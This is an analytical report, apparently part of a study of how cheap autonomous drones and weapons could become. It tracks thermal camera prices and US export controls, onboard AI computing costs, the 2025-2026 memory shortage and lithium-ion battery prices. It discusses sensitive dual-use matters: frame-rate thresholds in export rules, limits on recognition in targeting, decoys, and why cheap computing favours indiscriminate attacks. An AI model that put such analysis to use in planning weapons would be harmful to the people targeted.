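Thermal cameras are expensive partly because of the wavelengths they detect. These are typically 8 to 14 micrometres, more than ten times those of visible light, so the pixels can't usefully shrink as far. By 2019 the mainstream thermal pixel was approaching 12 micrometres across, compared with about one micrometre in a phone camera, so each thermal pixel takes up more than 100 times as much of the chip.

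Shrinking pixels has nevertheless brought large savings. Reducing their width from 35 micrometres to 12 cuts a detector's area by a factor of 8.5. Raytron introduced an 8-micrometre detector in 2021 and a 6-micrometre one in 2024, according to a company press release, *Top 5 Thermal Camera Manufacturers in 2025 Take 88% Market Share* (PR Newswire, 2025). Going from 12 to 6 would cut the area by another factor of four, but the lens would have to produce a sharper image.

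Sealing the detectors in a vacuum is the next expense. Makers used to cut the wafer into chips and seal each one in its own metal or ceramic package. They can now seal the whole wafer before cutting it. 睿创微纳 expected this to lower packaging costs from the order of RMB 1,000 per detector to the order of RMB 100, a saving of roughly a fifth of its average detector's selling price in 2018.

Thermal lenses may be harder to make cheaper. Ordinary glass blocks the infrared light that thermal cameras detect, so many of their lenses use germanium, a scarce metal. Yole Group's market study *Thermal Imaging and Sensing 2025* (2025) reports that supply problems and trade restrictions have led manufacturers to look for a substitute.

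### Thermal prices since 2000

Around 2000, a thermal imager for a soldier's rifle or a fire crew typically cost more than $10,000. General Motors was offering a simpler thermal display on one Cadillac model for about $2,000, but few drivers bought it.

The first phone-sized thermal cameras appeared in 2014. The American company FLIR, then the largest maker of civilian thermal cameras, sold a phone attachment for $349. Its detector had only 4,800 pixels, so an ordinary camera in the same case added outlines to the blurry thermal image. A few months later the start-up Seek Thermal sold an attachment with about 32,000 pixels for $199. By 2024 Chinese attachments with about 49,000 pixels sold for roughly $200 to $300.

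The entry price has therefore hardly changed since late 2014, and even the price per pixel is only slightly lower. Image quality and frame rate have improved. The American attachments of 2014 showed fewer than 9 frames a second because of export law, while the Chinese ones commonly show 25.

Prices for larger buyers fell more clearly. Raytron's prospectus gives three years of average prices before tax, with units sold in brackets. A core is a detector with its electronics, ready to build into another product.

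| Year | Detectors (RMB) | Cores (RMB) | Complete cameras (RMB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7,203 (4,045) | 24,866 (1,223) | 9,402 (2) |
| 2017 | 5,080 (15,835) | 22,894 (2,492) | 7,549 (1,542) |
| 2018 | 4,374 (36,356) | 18,238 (5,917) | 7,688 (14,660) |

The average price of a detector fell from about $1,080 to about $650 in two years, or 22 percent a year. In the table, a core cost more than twice as much as a complete camera in 2018. This is because makers of military systems bought most of the cores, while outdoor equipment shops bought the cameras.

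Raytron's production figures give a rough learning rate. The company made 11,860 detectors in 2016 and another 111,758 over the next two years, counting those it used in its own products. Assuming it made none before 2016, cumulative production doubled 3.4 times and the price fell 14 percent per doubling. This understates the decline per doubling, because Raytron had made some detectors before 2016. But Raytron also says that part of the price drop came from selling more low-resolution detectors to civilian customers, which makes the figure too high. With errors in both directions and only two years of data, 14 percent is a weak estimate. It is well below the 35 percent for Hesai's lidars.

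If the average had kept falling by 22 percent a year, it would now be about RMB 600, or $90. Retail prices suggest this is about right for small detectors, since the $200 price of a complete attachment also has to cover the lens, the electronics and the shop's margin. High-resolution detectors surely cost much more. Outsiders can't easily check the average, because 睿创微纳's *2024 年年度报告* (2025) includes no figures for units sold. Raytron says in the report that high prices still keep civilian demand well below its potential.

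The growth in volume is easier to see. In 2010, American companies sold about 198,000 uncooled thermal cameras, more than a third of them abroad. China's three main listed makers together sold about 44,000 infrared products in 2017. Raytron alone had the capacity to make 80,000 detectors a year in 2018. It can now make 3.4 million, including 2.6 million sealed a whole wafer at a time, according to its web page *Leader of Infrared Thermal Imaging*. That is still far fewer than the six billion ordinary image sensors the world buys each year.

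Cars could change that, as they did for lidar. American rules on automatic emergency braking, due to take effect in 2029, may require cars to detect pedestrians in the dark better than ordinary cameras can. Yole Group puts the potential US market at more than 10 million thermal imagers. In China, TechInsights' *Chinese Automakers Adopt Raytron, Will Night Vision See Demand Growth?* found Raytron's sensors only in premium models. Carmakers may also decide that better headlights, radar or ordinary cameras are enough, so thermal camera prices could collapse as lidar prices did, but this is far from certain.

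### American export controls

The US military paid for much of the early development of uncooled detectors in the 1980s, and the government has treated them as sensitive ever since. The State Department controls most detectors as military goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses many complete cameras as dual-use goods. The bureau's rules largely follow lists agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states, not including China, that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods.

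The rules distinguish cameras partly by frame rate. A camera that shows no more than 9 frames a second generally falls under a less restrictive entry in the Commerce Department's list. At that rate, a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves almost two metres between frames, compared with about 30 centimetres at 60 frames a second. A slow camera is fine for finding a leaking pipe or a lost hiker but poor at following something that moves. The first phone attachments stayed within the limit, which made them much easier to sell around the world.

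The rules for these slow cameras are lighter, but the bureau can still require a licence for them when it sees a risk of military use, according to the current regulations in eCFR, the US government's online code.

Until 2009, exporters needed a licence to send faster uncooled cameras anywhere except Canada. On 22 May 2009, the bureau removed this requirement for 36 countries, mostly in Europe, for cameras that ran at no more than 60 frames a second and had no more than 111,000 pixels, just enough for the common 384 by 288 format (Federal Register, 2009). The exemption did not cover military buyers or cameras that a customer would build into another civilian product, and exporters had to report their sales twice a year.

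The same rule tightened other controls. It required a licence for foreign-made military equipment containing these cameras, however small the American share of its value. It added the slower cameras to the list of goods that need a licence for certain military uses in China. It also controlled software that could raise a camera's frame rate above 9 frames per second, which could otherwise have been used to get around the limit. The bureau justified the changes on the grounds that foreign suppliers were multiplying, other governments had easier licensing, and the cameras had military uses. In its press release (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009), it stressed that American firms could compete more effectively in their main markets.

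Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed the market in its *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012), based on a survey of 45 companies. Exports of dual-use uncooled cameras had risen by 68 percent in 2010, the first full year under the new rule. The bureau noted that the rise coincided with the rule, but sales inside the United States, which the rule did not affect, also jumped that year. Recovery from the recession probably explains part of the increase.

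The review also found that the number of pixels, which the rule used as its dividing line, did not indicate whether an uncooled detector was for military use. In 2010, companies were selling 27 military-only camera models with 111,000 pixels or fewer, and only two with more than 310,000.

The government later asked for comments on stricter licensing of 9-frame-per-second cameras, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *DDTC and BIS Request Comments on Additional Proposals for Category XII*. The rule that followed, Bureau of Industry and Security (2016), extended controls on some infrared software and technology and on some sales to military users. But in 2024 the Bureau dropped the licence requirement for many cameras going to the armed forces of close allies.

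### Whether the controls moved the industry abroad

American companies complained for years that the export controls mostly helped their foreign rivals. When the Obama administration was reforming the controls, the Lexington Institute, a Washington think tank with funding from defence contractors, warned that American makers might be shut out of a market about to grow tenfold. It predicted that the US military would end up depending on countries like China and France for the detectors in its sights.

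The 2012 survey offers some support. American makers exported only a few hundred dual-use uncooled detectors between 2007 and 2010, and some blamed the military export rules for putting off foreign customers. French licensing was much looser and allowed sales to China. More than half of the American camera makers that bought detectors from suppliers got at least some of them from abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security also found that every size of uncooled detector it examined was available from outside the Wassenaar group. It estimated that the American share of world exports fell from 18.6 percent in 2002 to 8.2 percent in 2010, but this figure deserves little weight because the trade categories it is based on include many other goods.

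Chinese sources give much the same account. American firms would sell China only complete cameras, or cores with limits on resolution and frame rate, and France withheld its best detectors. In about 2006, several Chinese companies, including Raytron's future rivals, began developing their own detectors. The stock analyst 李勇鹏 (2019), in *高德红外与睿创微纳在红外成像领域对比*, says the foreign sales ban gave one of them, Guide Infrared, the opportunity to build its business. By 2019 Raytron was selling to 45 countries, including the United States. In 2024 Chinese makers shipped 60 percent of the world's thermal imagers, according to Yole Group.

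The controls probably gave Chinese firms a reason to begin earlier and a home market with weaker foreign competition, but most of their later growth would likely have come anyway. FLIR still had about 40 percent of the civilian market in 2014, decades after the controls began. Chinese makers gained much of their present share after 2020, when the pandemic created enormous demand for fever-detecting cameras and they expanded production fastest. They also had a large home market and a government that wanted a domestic chip industry. China came to dominate lidar too, without a comparable foreign ban to prompt it.

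The Lexington Institute's prediction was about half right. Western makers lost the cheap, high-volume end of the market, but the US military does not depend on Chinese detectors. Those makers have concentrated on defence and other demanding uses, where many customers can't or won't buy Chinese products.

The controls delayed access. Raytron's first detector dates from 2012, about three decades after the American work began, and its 2019 prospectus still described the Chinese army as short of thermal equipment. Some of that lag would have existed without controls because the technology is difficult, and French sales shortened the lag. My best reading of the record is that the controls delayed China's armed forces by several years, and perhaps delayed buyers with no industry of their own for longer, since they had to wait for someone else to make the cameras cheaply.

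That delay is now largely over. An armed group or small state that an American company turns away can turn to Chinese makers for a comparable camera, so access to the cheapest thermal cameras depends more on Chinese export policy than on American policy. Price is also still a bigger barrier for thermal cameras than for ordinary ones, since a $200 thermal camera, like a $125 lidar, adds a lot to the cost of an FPV drone.

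## Prices of onboard computing

From 2015 to 2024, the computing power per dollar of small boards for robots and drones grew by about 50% a year, and image-recognition software came to need far fewer operations. Then a shortage of memory chips pushed prices up, and many small computers cost much more in December 2026 than two years earlier.

### Why the machine has to do its own computing

A drone can send its pictures to a powerful computer elsewhere and get instructions back, as long as the radio link works. A jammer drowns out the signal by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, and hills and buildings can block it when the drone flies low. Without a radio link, the drone has to carry its own processor to keep recognizing things, unless it trails a fibre-optic cable. Delay is a problem even when the link works. A round trip to a distant computer might take a tenth of a second, and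 a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers two metres in that time.

The processor has to be fast enough without drawing too much power, weighing too much or costing too much. ResNet-50, a well-known image-recognition network from 2015, needs about 8 billion arithmetic operations to classify one 224-by-224-pixel image. At 30 images a second, that comes to about 250 billion operations a second. A 1280-by-720-pixel frame is 18 times as large, so processing all of it at the same rate would take about 4.5 trillion operations a second. Chips rarely reach their rated speed in practice, so the processor's rated speed has to be higher than the workload requires.

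An onboard computer's power use and weight both shorten a drone's flight time. A consumer camera drone that flies for 46 minutes on a 77 watt-hour battery uses about 100 watts. Adding a 15-watt computer would shorten the flight to about 40 minutes, even if the computer weighed nothing. With the same rotors, a drone that weighs 10 percent more needs about 15 percent more power to hover. A single data-centre AI chip can draw 700 watts, so it is impractical for a small drone whatever its price.

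### Computing power per dollar

The research group Epoch AI studied 24 kinds of AI chip sold between 2023 and 2025 and found that, after inflation, the average dollar spent on them bought about 49 percent more performance each year (90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. For earlier years, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives longer doubling times of 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, or about 33 and 40 percent growth a year.

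The recent rate is based on only three years of data and largely on one generation of chips. Performance per dollar hardly grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

Data-centre chips have also become better value by becoming bigger. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. A drone maker would rather have the old performance for a small fraction of the old price, and the data-centre figures don't show whether anyone sells such a chip.

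NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which robot makers use, are a better guide. The table gives the US prices of the smaller Jetson developer kits and their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is commonly used to run neural networks.

| Date | Kit | Price | Trillion operations a second | Billion operations a second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | TX1 | $599 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| March 2017 | TX2 | $599 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
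| March 2019 | Nano | $99 | 0.47 | 4.8 |
| May 2020 | Xavier NX | $399 | 6 | 15 |
| March 2023 | Orin Nano | $499 | 10 | 20 |
| December 2024 | Orin Nano Super | $249 | 17 | 68 |
| July 2026 | Orin Nano Super | $399 | 17 | 43 |

Between the 2015 and 2024 kits, performance per dollar grew about 41-fold, or 50 percent a year. This almost exactly matches Epoch AI's rate for data-centre chips, but the match is partly a coincidence, because the rate depends on the end date. Ending at March 2023 gives 40 percent a year, and ending at the July 2026 price gives 35 percent. The biggest jump in the table came in December 2024, when NVIDIA cut the price of its entry-level kit from $499 to $249 and raised its speed by 70 percent. The hardware was the same, but a software update let the chip run faster and draw more power. Owners of the older kit could install the update too.

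Rated speed is also an imperfect measure. NVIDIA's next entry-level board, the Jetson Orin Nano 2, is due in the first half of 2027. 凤凰网 reports a rating of 78 trillion operations a second, only 16 percent above the current board's 67 trillion. Both figures count simpler 8-bit operations. Yet according to NVIDIA, the new board runs AI models twice as fast because of faster memory and better processing units. In its 15-watt mode, it also needs 40 percent less power for the same performance, which may matter more to a drone maker than a lower price.

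NVIDIA has not announced a price for the new kit. At $399, it would do about 25 percent more work per dollar than the current kit did at $249 in December 2024, which would be slow progress over more than two years.

### Recognition with fewer operations

Better software lowers the cost of recognition even when chips stay the same. Researchers usually measure this improvement by counting the operations a network needs to reach a fixed accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

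*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI, 2020) compares how many operations trained networks need to run at a given level of accuracy. ShuffleNet was about as accurate as AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning, but came five years later and used 18 times fewer operations. The requirement had therefore halved roughly every 15 months. EfficientNet reached the higher accuracy of ResNet-50 with a tenth of the operations, three and a half years after ResNet-50.

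Much of this saving comes from a change in how networks filter images. Inside a network, an image becomes a stack of images, each marking a different feature, such as edges at a certain angle. A standard filter combines the whole stack at every step. Newer networks filter each image in the stack separately and then mix the results, which takes eight or nine times fewer multiplications for a typical filter and reduces accuracy only slightly.

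Cutting the number of operations doesn't increase speed proportionally, because the processor also spends time moving data. In tests on a phone-type processor, ShuffleNet ran about 13 times as fast as AlexNet, rather than the 18 times expected from its lower operation count.

Some of the faster rates of decline in circulation measure the computation needed to train a network, not the price of the hardware that runs it. *Compute & Hardware*, an online reference page, lists one such rate, a halving every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The estimate comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), which gives a plausible range of 4 to 25 months. A developer pays for training once, in a data centre, but every drone has to carry enough computing hardware to run the finished network.

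Progress also seems to have slowed for the smallest networks. Google's MobileNetV3 classified 75.2 percent of ImageNet's test images correctly in 2019, using 219 million multiply-and-add steps per image. The smallest MobileNetV4 network, released in 2024, used about 190 million steps and classified 73.8 percent correctly. Its designers concentrated on making it run faster on real phones, which the number of steps doesn't measure. Even so, the tenfold savings of the 2010s probably can't be repeated for networks this small.

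### Why language models are a poor guide

The best-known figures on the cost of AI show much steeper declines. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents a question less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline for language models at 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes only about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms. The rest comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

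These rates don't apply to vision on a drone. They measure what companies charge for answers from a data centre, where one chip serves many users at once and a price war can lower prices suddenly. A drone's processor serves only that drone, and the buyer pays its full price however little it is used. Language models also had more room to shrink. Developers have trained much smaller models that match the enormous early ones, whereas recognition networks already had to fit on phones in 2017.

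Language models could also matter to small machines because many can now interpret images. An ordinary recognition network only picks out categories it has learned, while a language model might describe a scene or follow an instruction about it. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. But such a card can draw several hundred watts, so a small drone would have to run a much weaker model.

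### The yearly fall in the cost of a fixed task

The cost of recognizing a given set of objects at a given accuracy is

cost of task = operations per task × price per operation

so the yearly gains from software and hardware multiply. An 18-fold saving in five years is a factor of 18^(1/5) = 1.78 a year. Combined with Epoch AI's 49 percent for hardware, this gives

1.78 × 1.49 = 2.65

The same money then buys 2.65 times as much recognition each year, so the cost of the task falls by 62 percent a year (1 − 1/2.65).

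That is an optimistic figure, since it pairs the software progress of 2012 to 2017 with the best recent hardware rate. A more cautious estimate uses the 35 percent a year from the Jetson series up to July 2026 and assumes, as a guess, that software now improves by 20 percent a year:

1.20 × 1.35 = 1.62

The cost then falls by 38 percent a year. After five years, computing that costs $100 today would cost about $9 at this rate and less than $1 at the faster one.

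A drone maker can't buy just $1 worth of computing, however, because every computer needs a processor, memory, connectors and a circuit board, which together set a minimum price. Raspberry Pi, a British company that makes small, cheap computers, sold its first model for $35 in 2012 with 256 megabytes of memory. In December 2025, $35 bought a Raspberry Pi 4 with four times the memory and a much faster processor. As with phone cameras, buyers have mostly received more for the same price. Once a task runs on the cheapest suitable board, further progress in chips or software adds functions but doesn't make the machine cheaper.

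### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

The long decline in computing prices stopped because AI data centres started outbidding other buyers for memory chips. Small computers use the same kinds of memory chip as phones, and making these chips takes up factory capacity that could be used to make memory for AI servers. By April 2026, Raspberry Pi was paying seven times as much for the memory in its Raspberry Pi 4 and 5 as it had a year before.

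The price of the 8-gigabyte Raspberry Pi 5 rose from $80 to $95 in December 2025, to $125 in February and to $175 in April (BGR (2026), *Not Even The Raspberry Pi Is Safe From The RAM Crisis*). In October the 2-gigabyte version rose to $77.50. On 2 November Raspberry Pi's founder announced the latest increase, another $80 on the 16-gigabyte version (Upton (2026), *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products*). That version still cost $385 on 5 December (James (2026), *Why the Raspberry Pi 5 now costs three times its launch price*).

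| Raspberry Pi 5 version | Launch price | Price in late 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | $45 | $45 | none |
| 2 GB | $50 | $77.50 | 55% |
| 8 GB | $80 | $175 | 119% |
| 16 GB | $120 | $385 | 221% |

All four versions have the same type of processor, so nearly all of the increase comes from memory. Going from 1 to 16 gigabytes cost $75 at launch prices, or $5 per extra gigabyte. It now costs $340, or about $23 per extra gigabyte.

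NVIDIA raised its Jetson prices in July 2026 without giving a reason. The entry-level kit went from $249 to $399, and the two larger kits from $1,999 to $3,499 and from $3,499 to $5,499, according to 凤凰网's *预算又不够了！英伟达上调Jetson全线价格* (2026). All three were out of stock on NVIDIA's US website. ServerNews' *NVIDIA повысила цены на модули Jetson* (2026) suggests the memory shortage as the cause, and the size of the increases supports this. The kits have 8, 64 and 128 gigabytes of memory, so their prices rose by about $19, $23 and $16 per gigabyte, similar to the $17 per gigabyte increase for the 16-gigabyte Raspberry Pi 5.

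The 60 percent price increase on the entry-level kit undid 14 to 19 months of hardware progress at the rates used above. Prices could take longer than that to return to the trend, because memory is still getting more expensive. The market research firm TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary memory to rise another 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026 (第一财经, *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%*, 2026). It forecasts smaller quarterly increases in 2027, starting at 5 to 10 percent and shrinking to between 0 and 5 percent by the end of the year (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026). Together, the 2027 increases would make memory 8 to 31 percent more expensive at the end of that year than a year earlier.

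Upton calls the squeeze temporary and promises to reverse the increases when memory gets cheaper. Memory prices have always risen and fallen in cycles, and high prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories. But demand is still growing fast. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory accounts for 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68 percent in 2027, when their total capital spending is also expected to grow by half. That would more than double their spending on memory in a year. Lower prices before 2028 seem unlikely unless the AI boom falters.

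The episode also shows that a learning curve can be badly wrong over a short period. A sevenfold increase in a year is 1.95 on a natural logarithmic scale, about five times the usual noise that Lafond and colleagues found for memory chips. A forecaster relying on their formula would have treated it as practically impossible. The cause was a surge in demand from an industry unrelated to drones.

Expensive memory affects autonomous weapons less than the headline prices suggest. The basic version of EfficientNet, an image-recognition model, has about 5 million parameters, which take up about 5 megabytes in a compact format. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes even after heavy compression. Memory prices therefore limit the use of language models on small machines much more than they limit plain image recognition. Specialized guidance modules, like those Ukrainian drone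 makers already buy, may also be less affected if they contain little memory.

### Training data, tests and decoys

A recognition network's accuracy depends on the examples it was trained on. ImageNet mostly contains ordinary photographs from the internet. A drone films vehicles from above, through smoke or with a thermal camera, and often when they are half hidden under trees. Someone has to collect thousands of such images and label them correctly. An army at war can use footage from its own drones, but most armed groups have far less footage and fewer people to label it.

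Networks also tend to do worse outside the data their developers used. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs in the same way as the originals, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Moving from summer to winter, or from one country's trucks to another's, changes the images much more.

To be 95 percent confident that a system makes a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive trials without one. Those trials support the claim only for similar conditions, so snow, dusk and city streets each need separate trials. Cheap processors lower the cost of simulated trials, but field trials still require aircraft, land and staff.

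An enemy who tries to fool the software makes all this harder. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a test of this in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA spent days training a robot to detect US Marines, who then tried to reach it undetected. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them, because it had learned to detect people walking.

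Decoys make an attack more expensive. If half of the apparent tanks in an area are dummies and the software can't distinguish them from real ones, an attacker needs twice as many drones per real tank. The price of each drone would have to halve just to offset this, and a cheaper processor alone saves far less than that.

These obstacles are lower for attackers who care little about whom they hit. A state that wants to strike tanks and spare ambulances needs good data and long testing, and must account for decoys. A group willing to attack any vehicle on a road, or any person in a crowd, can skip most of that work, so cheap computing helps indiscriminate attacks more than careful ones.

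## Battery prices

Adjusted for inflation, lithium-ion battery packs cost about 92 percent less in 2026 than in 2010, although their price rose by 5 percent in the last year. Small drones benefit less from cheaper batteries than cars do, because a battery's weight limits a drone much more than its price does.

### The price record

The research firm BloombergNEF (BNEF) surveys battery prices each year for vehicles and for stationary storage, the large batteries that store electricity for power grids and buildings. It measures the price per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of capacity for a pack, which is the cells plus their housing, wiring and control electronics. BNEF weights its average price by volume, so big orders dominate it.

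BNEF adjusts its past prices for inflation every year, so figures from different editions don't match. A chart of BNEF data from the law firm White & Case (2019) puts the 2010 price at $1,160 in 2018 dollars, while *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025) puts it at $1,474 in 2025 dollars. The last column below gives approximate conversions of the whole series to 2026 dollars, based on BNEF's own restatements and yearly changes.

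| Year | Price as published ($ per kWh) | Price in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,160 | 1,510 |
| 2011 | 899 | 1,170 |
| 2012 | 707 | 920 |
| 2013 | 650 | 850 |
| 2014 | 577 | 750 |
| 2015 | 373 | 490 |
| 2016 | 288 | 380 |
| 2017 | 214 | 280 |
| 2018 | 176 | 230 |
| 2019 | 156 | 200 |
| 2020 | 137 | 174 |
| 2021 | 132 | 164 |
| 2022 | 151 | 175 |
| 2023 | 139 | 151 |
| 2024 | 115 | 121 |
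| 2025 | 108 | 111 |
| 2026 | 117 | 117 |

The published prices for 2010 to 2018 are in 2018 dollars, and each later one is in the dollars of its own year.

The battery price fell by about 21 percent a year from 2010 to 2018, but by only 8 percent a year from 2018 to 2026. A learning curve predicts some slowing as an industry matures.

### Learning rates for lithium-ion cells

*Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2021) is the most thorough study of battery learning rates, and it covers cells rather than packs. It collected 25 series of cell prices and 27 of market size, and combined the most reliable into representative series. According to Our World in Data, which charts the study's data, the price of lithium-ion cells fell from $7,500 per kilowatt-hour in 1991, when companies began selling them, to $181 in 2018, both in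 2018 dollars.

Between 1992 and 2016 the price fell by 13 percent a year, or 20 percent for each doubling of cumulative output. That learning rate is close to the one for solar panels and well below the 35 percent for Hesai's lidars. Earlier studies of lithium-ion cells had found anything from 14 to 30 percent. Ziegler and Trancik show that much of this spread comes from choices about what to measure:

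| Price | Measure of output | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | Energy capacity | 18.9% |
| All cells | Number of cells | 20.4% |
| Cylindrical cells | Number of all cells | 21.7% |
| Cylindrical cells | Number of cylindrical cells | 24.0% |
| All cells, adjusted for energy density | Number of cells | 26.6% |
| Cylindrical cells, adjusted for energy density | Number of cylindrical cells | 30.9% |

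The average cell came to hold more energy, so output grew faster in kilowatt-hours than in cells. Measuring output in kilowatt-hours spreads the same price fall over more doublings, which lowers the learning rate. The last two rows divide the price per kilowatt-hour by energy density, the energy a cell stores per litre, so a battery that stores the same energy in half the space counts as twice as good. The researchers admit that giving price and density equal weight is arbitrary, but an unadjusted rate leaves out an improvement that makers of phones and cars paid for.

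Forecasts also depend heavily on which years the price data cover. When Ziegler and Trancik extrapolated the price series behind earlier studies, the projected dates for cells to reach $75 per kilowatt-hour in 2018 dollars ranged from 2009 to 2027. BNEF's average cell price in 2024 was about $63 in the same dollars, so the earliest date was at least nine years too early and the latest at least three years too late.

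Of the measures in the study, the cumulative number of patent filings tracked the price of cells best, with the price falling 40 percent each time that number doubled. That is only a correlation, but in an MIT article about a separate study of what lowered costs, Ziegler says research and development contributed most, even long after the first cells went on sale. Battery prices would therefore probably keep falling for some years if car sales stalled, although companies might then spend less on research.

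### The price rise of 2026

The 2026 increase was the second since BNEF's series began. The first, in 2022, followed a jump in the cost of raw materials. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) breaks down the new figures and works out the 2025 prices from the changes BNEF reported:

| | 2025 ($ per kWh, restated) | 2026 ($ per kWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World average | 111 | 117 | +5% |
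| Stationary storage | 72 | 89 | +23% |
| Electric cars | 102 | 104 | +2% |
| China | 86 | 88 | +2% |
| North America | 125 | 145 | +16% |
| Europe | 135 | 130 | −4% |
| India | 117 | 121 | +3% |

Most of the pressure on battery prices came from energy storage. BNEF expected the world to install 45 percent more storage in 2026 than the year before (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*). Chinese demand in particular beat expectations, and lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, the cheapest kind, ran short. Materials also cost more. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), lithium was more than twice as expensive at the start of 2026 as a year earlier.

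Governments added to the increase. *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026) reports that China cut its tax rebate on battery exports from 9 to 6 percent in April and introduced a 2 percent consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries in September. In North America, tariffs and the cost of local production caused most of the increase.

The storage price had also been unusually low. It fell by 45 percent in 2025, when Chinese factories made more than twice as many storage cells as the world installed. McKerracher, of BNEF, attributes that year's lower battery prices to better technology and factories as well as thinner profit margins. But a glut can hold prices down only until demand catches up, as it did in 2026. Even after the rise, storage packs cost about a third less than in 2024.

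BNEF expects the average battery price to fall again in 2027. Evelina Stoikou, its head of battery supply chain research, told Kothari for *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that prices peaked in early 2026 and that there is now "definitely a downward trend". But Xiao (2026) reports in *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes* that major Chinese manufacturers were still raising their storage cell prices in September. The new consumption tax took effect that month and may explain part of the increase.

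Cheaper lithium is the best reason to expect battery prices to fall. An executive at the Chinese energy company Envision told Lu's newspaper that lithium carbonate had dropped from a peak of about RMB 210,000 a tonne to around RMB 80,000. He thinks this alone could cut the cost of storage systems by more than 15 percent. Chinese tax changes will put upward pressure on prices, since the export rebate ends on 1 January 2027 and the consumption tax doubles to 4 percent that September.

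### How good the forecasts were

A year before the 2026 rise, BNEF predicted a 3 percent fall, from $108 to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). The actual price was $117, which is $12 above the forecast, but part of that gap is inflation, since $108 in 2025 is equivalent to $111 in 2026. Assuming the forecast was in 2025 dollars, the actual price was about $114 in the same dollars, or 8 percent above the forecast. This error is fairly ordinary and smaller than the 15 percent yearly noise that Lafond and colleagues found for solar panels.

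Earlier forecasts allow a wider test. In 2020, BNEF predicted a price of $101 for 2023 (Energy-Storage.News, *Battery pack prices reported below US$100/kWh for first time*, 2020). A year later, it expected $135 in 2022 and less than $100 by 2024 (Energy-Storage.News, *BloombergNEF*, 2021). After prices rose for the first time, it raised its 2023 forecast to $152 and delayed the fall below $100 to 2026 (AltEnergyMag, *LITHIUM-ION BATTERY PACK PRICES RISE FOR FIRST TIME*, 2022). In 2024, it expected a $3 fall in 2025 (Energy-Storage.News, *Lithium-ion battery pack prices fall 20% in 2024*, 2024). The table converts each outcome into the dollars of the year BNEF made the forecast.

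| Forecast made | Year forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | $135 | $141 | 5% higher |
| 2022 | 2023 | $152 | $130 | 15% lower |
| 2024 | 2025 | $112 | $106 | 5% lower |
| 2025 | 2026 | $105 | $114 | 8% higher |
| 2020 | 2023 | $101 | $119 | 18% higher |
| 2021 | 2024 | under $100 | $97 | correct |
| 2022 | 2026 | under $100 | about $100 | borderline |

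The four one-year forecasts were off by 8 percent on average, which is as much as the price has typically fallen in a year since 2018. They got the direction right only twice, in 2022 and 2025. BNEF's expectation of cheaper batteries in 2027 is reasonable, but its forecasting record is not a strong reason to rely on that expectation.

Two of the three longer forecasts were surprisingly accurate. The price spike of 2022 and the glut that followed largely cancelled out, and the price dropped to about $96 (in 2022 dollars) in 2025 before climbing back. Some of this was luck, as the 2020 forecast shows. Stoikou says that in the future, too, policy and shortages can move prices in the near term but typically won't change their path over five or ten years.

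### What a small drone's battery costs

The 320 prices for 2025 in BNEF's survey were for batteries used in cars, buses, commercial vehicles, two- and three-wheelers and stationary storage, according to DieselNet's *BNEF* (2025). The survey doesn't cover drones. Its smallest packs, for two- and three-wheelers, cost $133 per kilowatt-hour, 23 percent more than the average.

The recent fall also owes a lot to carmakers and storage companies switching to LFP cells, which use cheap iron instead of nickel and cobalt. In 2025 an LFP pack cost $81 per kilowatt-hour and a nickel-based one $128, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). Part of the fall in the average is therefore a change in product mix. LFP cells suit drones badly because they typically store about a third less energy per kilogram, a drawback that hardly matters for storage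 batteries in a shipping container.

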